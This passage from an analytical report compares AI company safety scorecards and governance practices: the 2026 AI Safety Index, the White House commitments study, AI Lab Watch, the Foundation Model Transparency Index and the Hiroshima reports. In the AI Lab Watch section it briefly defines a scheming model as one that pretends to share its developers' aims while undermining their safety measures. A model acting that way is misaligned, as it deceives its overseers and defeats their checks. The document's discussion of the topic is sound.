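The edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute chose them using a public ranking of models from April 2026 and evidence that they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten but kept its place for one more edition.

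Staff at the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

In April the institute also sent the companies a survey, which had 35 questions according to the report's methods section and 34 according to the survey's introduction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not answered. Companies could skip questions, and the institute published the answers.

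Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Five are professors who work on AI. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Trager and one of the professors, Stuart Russell, also answered the 2023 expert survey, so the Index and that survey partly reflect the same people's views.

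Each reviewer read the evidence on a domain's indicators and gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer grading governance could treat a company's legal structure as decisive or barely consider it. To keep grades consistent, the institute described what each letter should mean. In governance, a B is for "defined governance roles and accountability measures" with minor gaps, and an F is for governance that is absent or exists in name only.

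The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them twice. Suppose three reviewers give a company B, C+ and C for governance. Its domain score is:

(3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.43

A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

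### How letters hide small changes

The institute publishes overall results as both numbers and letters, but domain results only as letters. The overall scores in the last two editions are all consistent with rounding down, where a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although it is much closer to 2.7 (a B-) than to 2.3 (a C+). OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just short of a C+. One passage of the report calls OpenAI's result a C+, but the tables give it a C.

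OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and the new table marks its lower grade with a downward arrow. Its score fell by only 0.03, from an earlier score of 2.31, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C and has no arrow.

A fall of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's practices got worse. If one of five reviewers lowers a company's grade in one domain by one step, the company's overall score falls by about 0.01. Trager joined the panel between the two editions, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Either change could have moved the score by that much.

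The domain letters also seem to be rounded down. Converting Meta's six letters back into numbers gives an average of 1.05, but its published overall score is 1.32. All nine companies have overall scores above the average of their letters, as rounding down would produce. The effect is largest at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

The next table combines these results with the domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Each cell gives the Winter 2025 result followed by the Summer 2026 result.

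| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, 2.66 | B-, B | C+, B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31, 2.28 | C+, C | C+, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, 2.01 | C-, C- | C+, C |
| Meta | 1.10, 1.32 | D, D+ | D+, C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12, 0.88 | D, F | D-, D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, 0.87 | D+, D- | F, D- |
| xAI | 1.17, 0.65 | D, F | D+, D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, 0.47 | D, F | F, F |
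| Mistral | not rated, 0.33 | not rated, F | not rated, F |

### What the governance grade measures

The governance and accountability domain has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing. None is about internal audit, risk officers or risk committees.

The structure indicator covers whether a company's legal form and ownership would let it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a benefit to society. The five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. xAI gave up a similar status in May 2024, and SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026. For the other six companies, the grading sheet has little more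 than the words "for-profit company".

These arrangements affect who appoints the directors but do not determine whether the directors receive accurate information about risks, the problem internal audit is meant to solve.

The institute considers how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy. To assess policy quality, its staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The others averaged 0.5 or less.

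Even the leading companies did badly on checking whether their whistleblowing systems work. No company got any points for measuring its system's effectiveness or for having outsiders audit and certify it. Meta earned the only points in this group of criteria, for training its staff.

Google's average appears to be wrong. Google scored 10 on each of the four items specific to AI safety, but the sheet lists the average of those items as 9. Correcting this would raise Google's overall average to about 5.8, the highest of the nine companies, even though Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Most of the sheet's evidence for Google came from the company's own survey answers.

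Anthropic still got a B and Google DeepMind a C-. Since their policies scored about the same, the gap probably comes from company structure, openness or track record. The sheet lists no known retaliation cases at Anthropic. Google's entries include an engineer's tribunal claim that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes the claim. The entries also include a sales employee's whistleblowing claim, which a judge dismissed.

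Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about working there. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The sheet also lists OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason. Such cases help show whether staff can safely object, but most of those on the sheet have little to do with catastrophic risks from AI.

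Whistleblowing can count for far more in the AI Safety Index's governance grade than in SaferAI's rating, so a company could raise that grade a good deal by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, without appointing a risk officer or an auditor.

### Where audit and risk officers appear

The evidence on these practices is in the safety frameworks domain, under an indicator called "risk governance" that the institute adapted from SaferAI. Reviewers gave a single grade for this indicator and those based on SaferAI's other three dimensions, so a company with a B- for safety frameworks could have good or poor risk governance. They received the evidence for all six domains and could have considered audit when grading governance and accountability, but did not have to.

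This table summarises the evidence on the five companies that have published frameworks.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who advises or oversees risk work | Audit | Board's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly outside review of procedural compliance | Receives risk reports and must approve some of them |
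| OpenAI | Company leaders | Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security controls | Safety and Security Committee can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | No risk officer or advisory committee specified | None described | No committee named |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Director of Alignment and Risk; internal governance function | None described | Oversees compliance; power over releases unspecified |
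| xAI | Not specified | Owners of individual risks | None described | No oversight body named |

Meta's governance looks more developed here than in SaferAI's rating, which covered an older framework. Meta's new framework, published in April 2026, makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments and requires the Chief AI Officer to approve releases. An internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk. The framework also refers to accountability "across all lines of defense", a phrase from the three lines model.

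However, it describes no internal or external audit, so it leaves out the third line. The Chief AI Officer both supervises the assessments and approves releases. Meta is still developing reporting rules under which complaints about breaches of the framework would go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. An employee could therefore be complaining to the people responsible for the breach.

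xAI's framework allows for releasing a model despite a worrying test result if the expected benefits outweigh the risks, but does not specify who would make that judgement. The three Chinese companies have signed an industry commitment to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security. They have not published frameworks of their own, so the grading sheet has almost nothing on how they make decisions.

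Audit can have only a small effect on a company's overall grade. It is one of six parts of the risk governance indicator, which is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted everything equally, audit's share of the total would be:

1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%

In SaferAI's rating it is 5%. Reviewers can give audit more weight, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

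The grading sheet also quotes rules with stronger audit provisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board assurance about risk management. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires an independent audit of compliance every year. The institute gave reviewers these rules as background, not as grading criteria.

### What companies reported in the survey

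The survey has four sections, which cover whistleblowing (sixteen questions), outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. None is devoted to internal audit, risk officers or board committees. In one question, companies could select a "Chief Compliance or Risk Officer" as someone to whom staff can report concerns. OpenAI did, but the option combines two jobs, so its answer does not show that it has a risk officer.

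Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that the staff who handle whistleblowing can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. If these answers are accurate, those staff have more power than most of the companies' frameworks give anyone who challenges a release. But they can use it only when somebody makes a report, while an internal auditor can look for problems without one.

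The institute also asked companies to name their technical safety teams and estimate how many people work in them. OpenAI listed eight areas of work under two leaders, Anthropic named four fields of research, and Meta named its teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". These answers do not show whether the people working on safety can delay a release.

One survey question was how much of its safety framework each company had implemented. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs. Companies that answered "most" were asked to list what was missing, but neither did. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", although it had published the current version of its framework a year earlier.

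These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the body that decides on releases, and a vague promise is easier to implement in full than a detailed one. OpenAI may also have been more candid. But its answer does show that a framework may not describe what a company already does. SaferAI gave OpenAI's policy the second-highest score, yet OpenAI reported in 2026 that the policy was not fully in place.

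OpenAI also answered that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. Z.ai reported that it must notify a regulator. Google DeepMind quoted its framework, under which it "aims to" share information with governments when a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not mitigated.

### Who should be able to stop a release

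The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. According to the grading sheet, the group reviewed test results before GPT-5's release in 2025 and concluded that the reasoning version had reached the "High" capability level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI then prepared a report on those safeguards, and outsiders tested them.

This is better evidence than a promise in a framework, because OpenAI followed the procedure for a real model. But the account mentions no disagreement between the group and OpenAI's leaders, so it does not show what happens when the group objects to a release the leaders want.

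Removing the override would prevent leaders from ignoring an objection, but it would also make the group's advice binding. The group would then in effect be deciding on releases, and somebody else would have to challenge its decisions. OpenAI could instead require its leaders to report every override, with reasons, before the release, so that the board's Safety and Security Committee has time to reverse the decision.

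The institute recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit for Google DeepMind. It says outsiders cannot tell which body, if any, could stop a release there without the executives' agreement. Its recommendations for Meta include setting up audits of the company's safety framework. These proposals are closer to the practices experts endorsed in 2023 than its proposal for OpenAI is.

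In its summary, the institute writes that Google DeepMind has "no internal or external audit mechanism", but the grading sheet shows only that the company's framework does not describe one. Google DeepMind could answer part of the criticism by disclosing whether Alphabet's internal auditors examine AI safety decisions and who receives their findings.

### Weaker promises to pause

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This finding drew the most attention, and Axios presented it as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

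Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Its 2026 policy makes such delays depend partly on whether it believes it has a significant lead over its rivals. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm had not increased. One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own.

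The companies argue that one developer's pause may achieve little if others carry on. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. But the pause would begin only if several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The institute objects that these proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Its reviewers want each company to keep a promise that does not depend on its competitors.

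These changes make internal governance more important. When a promise depends on rivals, someone has to judge how far ahead the rivals are and how careful they are, usually with incomplete information. Executives who want to release a model have a reason to judge their rivals harshly. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if such comparisons play a major part in the decision. At OpenAI, the leaders decide, but the board's committee can overrule them.

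The grades do not clearly reflect the finding. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers credited the company with detailed risk definitions, an accountable officer and outside reviews, which may have outweighed the weaker promise. Readers cannot check this because the index does not publish its weights or individual reviewers' grades.

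### How the grades have changed since 2024

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in late 2024, covering six companies. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, gives Anthropic's overall grade as C. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, got D+ or lower, and Meta failed. The institute published a second edition in July 2025 and a third, covering eight companies and 35 indicators, that December. In 2026 the institute added Mistral and two more indicators.

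Governance grades can be compared most reliably between the last two editions, because both used four indicators in that domain and the panel was largely the same. Anthropic and Meta each rose one step, OpenAI fell one step, and Google DeepMind stayed at C-. Alibaba Cloud fell two steps, and xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from D to F.

New evidence could explain some of these changes. Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy in early 2026, and OpenAI dismissed the executive who had opposed the erotica feature. But the grading sheet repeats its earlier entries on company structure for both companies. A one-step change could also come from Trager's arrival or from a reviewer changing their mind.

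The drops in Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades are harder to explain by the companies' conduct. The sheet lists no whistleblowing policy and no reported retaliation for either company. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave some credit for the absence of known incidents. If more reviewers withheld that credit in 2026, both grades could have fallen without any change at the companies.

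Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case in which Alibaba dismissed an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F with no reported cases. Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation, which may have earned it some credit. The difference in scores may also be tiny, since 0.70 is a D- and 0.69 is an F.

### Criticisms of the Index and the institute's replies

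The Index is hard to check because it has no fixed weights that outsiders could change to recalculate the ranking, as they can with SaferAI's. The institute replies that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most important. It acknowledges that this freedom can make grades less consistent, and relies on written grade descriptions to limit the problem. Publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously would show readers how much the reviewers disagreed.

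The Index also depends on what companies disclose. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private, and that it has to assume official statements are true. It sent out the survey partly to fill these gaps. But apart from Z.ai, the four companies that did not answer have the lowest governance grades, so low grades may partly reflect unwillingness to cooperate. One of the 37 indicators explicitly rewards companies for completing the survey.

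Disclosure is a particular problem for the Chinese companies. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and according to the grading sheet, China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each indicator so that they do not judge these companies by American and European norms alone. These summaries may help reviewers interpret a missing policy, but they cannot show how a company treats staff who raise concerns.

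Another criticism is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. When it released the July 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, argued in a statement that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards, an argument that low grades support. One indicator in the information sharing domain also rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company could disagree with that policy and still have excellent internal audit.

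The institute mainly replies that the grades are assigned by independent experts it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they used. Tegmark said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody". Using independent experts and publishing the evidence are reasonable safeguards, but the institute still chooses the reviewers, indicators and evidence, and its own staff scored the whistleblowing policies.

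The institute shows little sign of favouring its past supporters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Elon Musk supported it early on, but his company xAI has one of the lowest grades. When the newspaper asked the companies to comment on the Winter 2025 edition, xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies," and Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety and governance as its models advance.

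## Scorecards of pledges kept and practices disclosed

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

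### How eight pledges became 30 items

The White House document is three pages long and doesn't specify what would count as keeping a pledge. Wang and colleagues took 30 excerpts from it and turned each into a yes-or-no item with its own criterion. For example, in a pledge about research on AI's risks to society, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product, to advance safety research, to advance privacy and to protect children. This became four items. A company passed the first if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

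A company scored 1 on an item if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents, and 0 if they didn't. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which the AI Safety Index does use. A 0 can therefore mean that a company broke its pledge or that it kept it without publishing proof. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. But about half of the final scores were 1, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Vague wording in the pledges caused many of the disagreements.

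### What the companies scored

| Company | Items met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |
| Average | 16 | 53% |

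The paper is inconsistent about Palantir. In the text, the company scores 37% overall and zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. In the tables, it scores 47% overall and gets all three points for protecting weights. Those three points also explain why the paper gives the average score for that pledge as both 17% and 23%. The scores above are the ones that fit the published average of 53%. They also put Scale AI one item higher than the text does.

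All 16 companies received a passing score for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as marketing. They also received one for joining a forum to share safety practices, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. No company received a passing score for helping citizens understand the technology.

Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

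### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The top six companies are the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Each scored at least 66%, and their average was 74.4%. The other ten averaged 40.7%. The item scores show where the two groups differed most:

| Pledge | Items | Six members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
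| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues gave Forum members credit on two items, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because of their membership. Without those items, members would average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, so the gap would shrink only from 33.8 percentage points to 30.5.

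The pledges also suit some companies better than others. A company that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking much the same of all 16 companies. Poor fit can't fully explain the low scores, though, because Cohere, Stability AI and Apple all build models and scored 43%, 37% and 13%.

Another possibility is that the members were more willing from the start. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges were closer to what the July signatories were already doing. But six of those seven were Forum members by the end of 2024, so the effects of signing early and of membership are hard to separate. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

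The Forum may have helped its members too, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to make voluntary commitments easier to meet. Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, seven months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, scored lowest of the six members. They may have scored lower because they had less time to benefit from the Forum, or because the four founders cared more about safety.

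Finally, the members may be better at publishing evidence of their practices. A company with a large policy staff can write up its red teaming where researchers will find it, while a smaller company may run the same tests without reporting them. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to answer that question.

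### How a company passes an item

A pass can reveal little, as the item on insider threats shows. The companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. To pass, a company had to have such a programme covering its models or AI services. Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that one existed.

The pass does not show whether the programme works. The criterion dropped the word "robust", and the evidence was a sentence in a policy. Outsiders don't know how many employees the programme covers, whether it has caught anyone, or what would happen if a tester with an employee's access tried to copy the weights. An internal auditor could find out and tell the board, but the study has no item on whether a company employs one.

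OpenAI failed the same item. It may have had a better programme than Anthropic's but not disclosed it, since describing how a company detects theft can help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but argue that companies could disclose somewhat more without harm, because at least one company had met each of the three items on protecting weights.

The researchers were also lenient in giving credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Still, the researchers did not simply accept companies' claims. Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting security flaws as meeting a pledge, but it got no point because it didn't specify that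 the scheme covered its AI systems.

None of the 30 items covers internal audit, a board committee or a risk officer, because the White House pledges did not include them. Only Google and Inflection passed the closest item, which is about empowering trust and safety teams. Both had built safety assessments into their pre-launch checks and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Amazon failed because it described training its employees but did not indicate that a safety team had any authority. Companies were much more willing to publish what their models can do than to show that anyone inside the company can hold a model back.

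### Which companies have published a Seoul framework

The main promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check, because they promised to publish a safety framework. A company with no public framework has not kept that promise, whatever it does in private.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the documents companies have published. Eight signatories are not among the twelve companies that SaferAI scored. Six of them have published no such document: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Z.ai, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for managing severe risks.

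A count of frameworks can miss governance, as IBM's case shows. A company could describe its risk committee and auditors in detail and still count as having no framework. Cohere counts as having one, although SaferAI gave the company only 7% for risk governance. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch (2025) was a website on which one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make AI safer and looked for public information on whether each company was taking them. A company could therefore lose points for not doing something it had never promised. The table shows the weights and the three highest-scoring companies in July 2025.

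| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing harm from scheming models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Supporting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
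| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures. Extreme security can protect a model from the most capable intelligence services.

Anthropic's total shows how much depends on the weights:

(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.5

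Supporting safety research contributes 9.5 of these points, more than a third of the total, although a company can publish excellent research without requiring its chief executive to act on the results.

None of the seven categories is about audit, the board or a risk officer. Stein-Perlman was mainly worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and chose weights by how much each criterion mattered for safety and how much it could reveal about a company. The site also listed companies' commitments and "integrity incidents", which bear more directly on whether companies keep their promises, but neither list was a category in the scorecard.

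When the redesigned scorecard came out in May 2025, Stein-Perlman admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader asked why, then, it displayed so many numbers, and Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question was fair, because Stein-Perlman had called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

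Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, giving no reason in the notice but leaving open the possibility of returning or handing it to someone else. The scores are now more than a year old and cover none of the changes companies made to their safety policies in 2026. A scorecard that one person runs can end whenever that person moves on, and then nobody can use it to tell whether a company has improved.

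### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies reveal about their models, including the data and computing power behind them and how people use them. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, whose method came from an earlier edition of the index.

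The team asked companies to report on 100 items. Seven of the 13 companies it scored did so. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, the team gathered the information itself, with some help from AI agents. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

Three items relate to risk governance. They cover oversight mechanisms, whistleblower protection, and how the employees who develop and deploy the model are organised. No item is specifically about internal audit, a risk officer or a board committee, and a company that disclosed nothing about its internal oversight could still score 97.

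Companies also earn points on the index for disclosing a practice, whatever the practice is. In 2024, several gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data. As in SaferAI's rating, a company can score higher for describing a weak oversight body than for having a strong one it never mentions. This is reasonable for a transparency index, since outsiders can criticise a weak arrangement only if they know about it.

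The results may help explain why Forum members did well on the White House pledges. The five members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, so they do not publish more than other companies on every subject. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, the members may have published more about their White House pledges because breaking a promise to the president's office would look worse than keeping quiet about training data.

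The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this may partly reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because the team changed the items and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, scores also fell at companies in both editions, by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because researchers had to compile its information in 2025.

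### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary system in which organisations report on how their practices compare with the code. Reports from nineteen companies appeared that April, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

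The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, summarises reports that 20 organisations wrote about themselves. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, advisory firms and research institutions. Governance is one of the report's six subjects, alongside risk management, transparency, content authentication, safety research and global interests.

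When it announced the findings, the OECD (2025) highlighted that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand how models behave. These methods mainly examine models, and a company could use all of them without having an auditor or a board committee to check what executives do with the results.

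Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), reviewing the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. It also left unclear who the reports were for and how anyone should use them. Several companies told the organisers that writing the reports had helped them internally. For example, a company may discover while writing that nobody is responsible for a particular risk, though readers of the finished report would probably not learn this.

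The OECD later put the number of first-round reports at 25. It has since opened a second version to a wider range of organisations, including ones that only deploy AI. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD promises another review, based on reports received by 1 September 2026. The wider range of organisations may make frontier developers even harder to compare with one another.

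## Practices experts endorsed and companies adopted, compared one by one

When Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in spring 2023, large majorities wanted AI companies to have internal auditors, a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. The researchers found no public evidence that the labs had any of the three and called this "a noticeable gap". OpenAI has since set up a board committee for safety, and Anthropic has an executive whose job is close to a risk officer's. There is much less evidence of internal audit.

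| Practice | Experts who agreed, 2023 | Found at labs, 2023 | SaferAI's marks for 12 frameworks, March 2026 | Leading developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 86% | None | Best 50%; seven at 0% | Microsoft mentions it; no developer is known to have auditors who examine AI risk and report to the board |
| Board risk committee | 81% | None | Best 90%; seven at 0% | OpenAI has one; Anthropic's full board receives risk reports |
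| Chief risk officer | 79% | None | Best 75%; nine at 0% | Anthropic has a close equivalent; Meta and OpenAI have partial ones |
| ERM or central risk function | 57% (ERM) | Not reported | Best 50%; nine at 0% (central function) | None known to cover all of a company's risks |
| Third-party governance audit | 86% | Not reported | Best 90%; one at 0% (outside checks of any kind) | Anthropic promises a yearly review of procedural compliance; none is known to commission a full governance audit |

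The evidence for the last column is uneven. OpenAI published several accounts of its safety work in autumn 2026. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the column relies on what the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026 for its AI Safety Index. For Microsoft, it relies on the framework that SaferAI scored.

The survey counted Microsoft as a lab, and Schuett had written a year earlier that Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, already had internal audit teams. "None" in the 2023 column therefore probably means that no lab was known to have a team auditing the risks of advanced AI. The researchers gave the finding in a single sentence and did not describe how they searched.

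### Internal audit

The experts endorsed an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. SaferAI looked for an independent team with the power to review both risks and controls. Few companies state in their frameworks whom their auditors report to, so the two columns measure different things. A company whose auditors reported to the chief executive could still earn marks from SaferAI without having the kind of team the experts endorsed.

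The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It does not mention an internal audit team, but OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year, taking account of factors that its legal team considers, such as new laws and incidents elsewhere in the industry. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, it will draw up a plan to correct this.

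A yearly assessment could catch failures, but OpenAI's lawyers could not give independent assurance about the framework because they also oversee changes to it.

OpenAI probably does some internal auditing in a narrower area, information security. It lists certification under the security standard ISO 27001 among its safeguards. That standard requires a company to audit its own security management at regular intervals, using impartial auditors. The auditors must report to the relevant managers, but not necessarily to the board. They examine how the company protects information, including its model weights, but don't have to assess whether a model is safe to release.

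Listing on a stock market brings further auditing, mainly of a company's accounts. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, which requires listed companies to have an audit committee that oversees accounting and financial reporting. The committee could also ask for audits of AI risk, but the listing rules don't require it to.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director. An auditor of release decisions would be more independent if they reported to directors from outside management rather than to the chair.

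### Board risk committees

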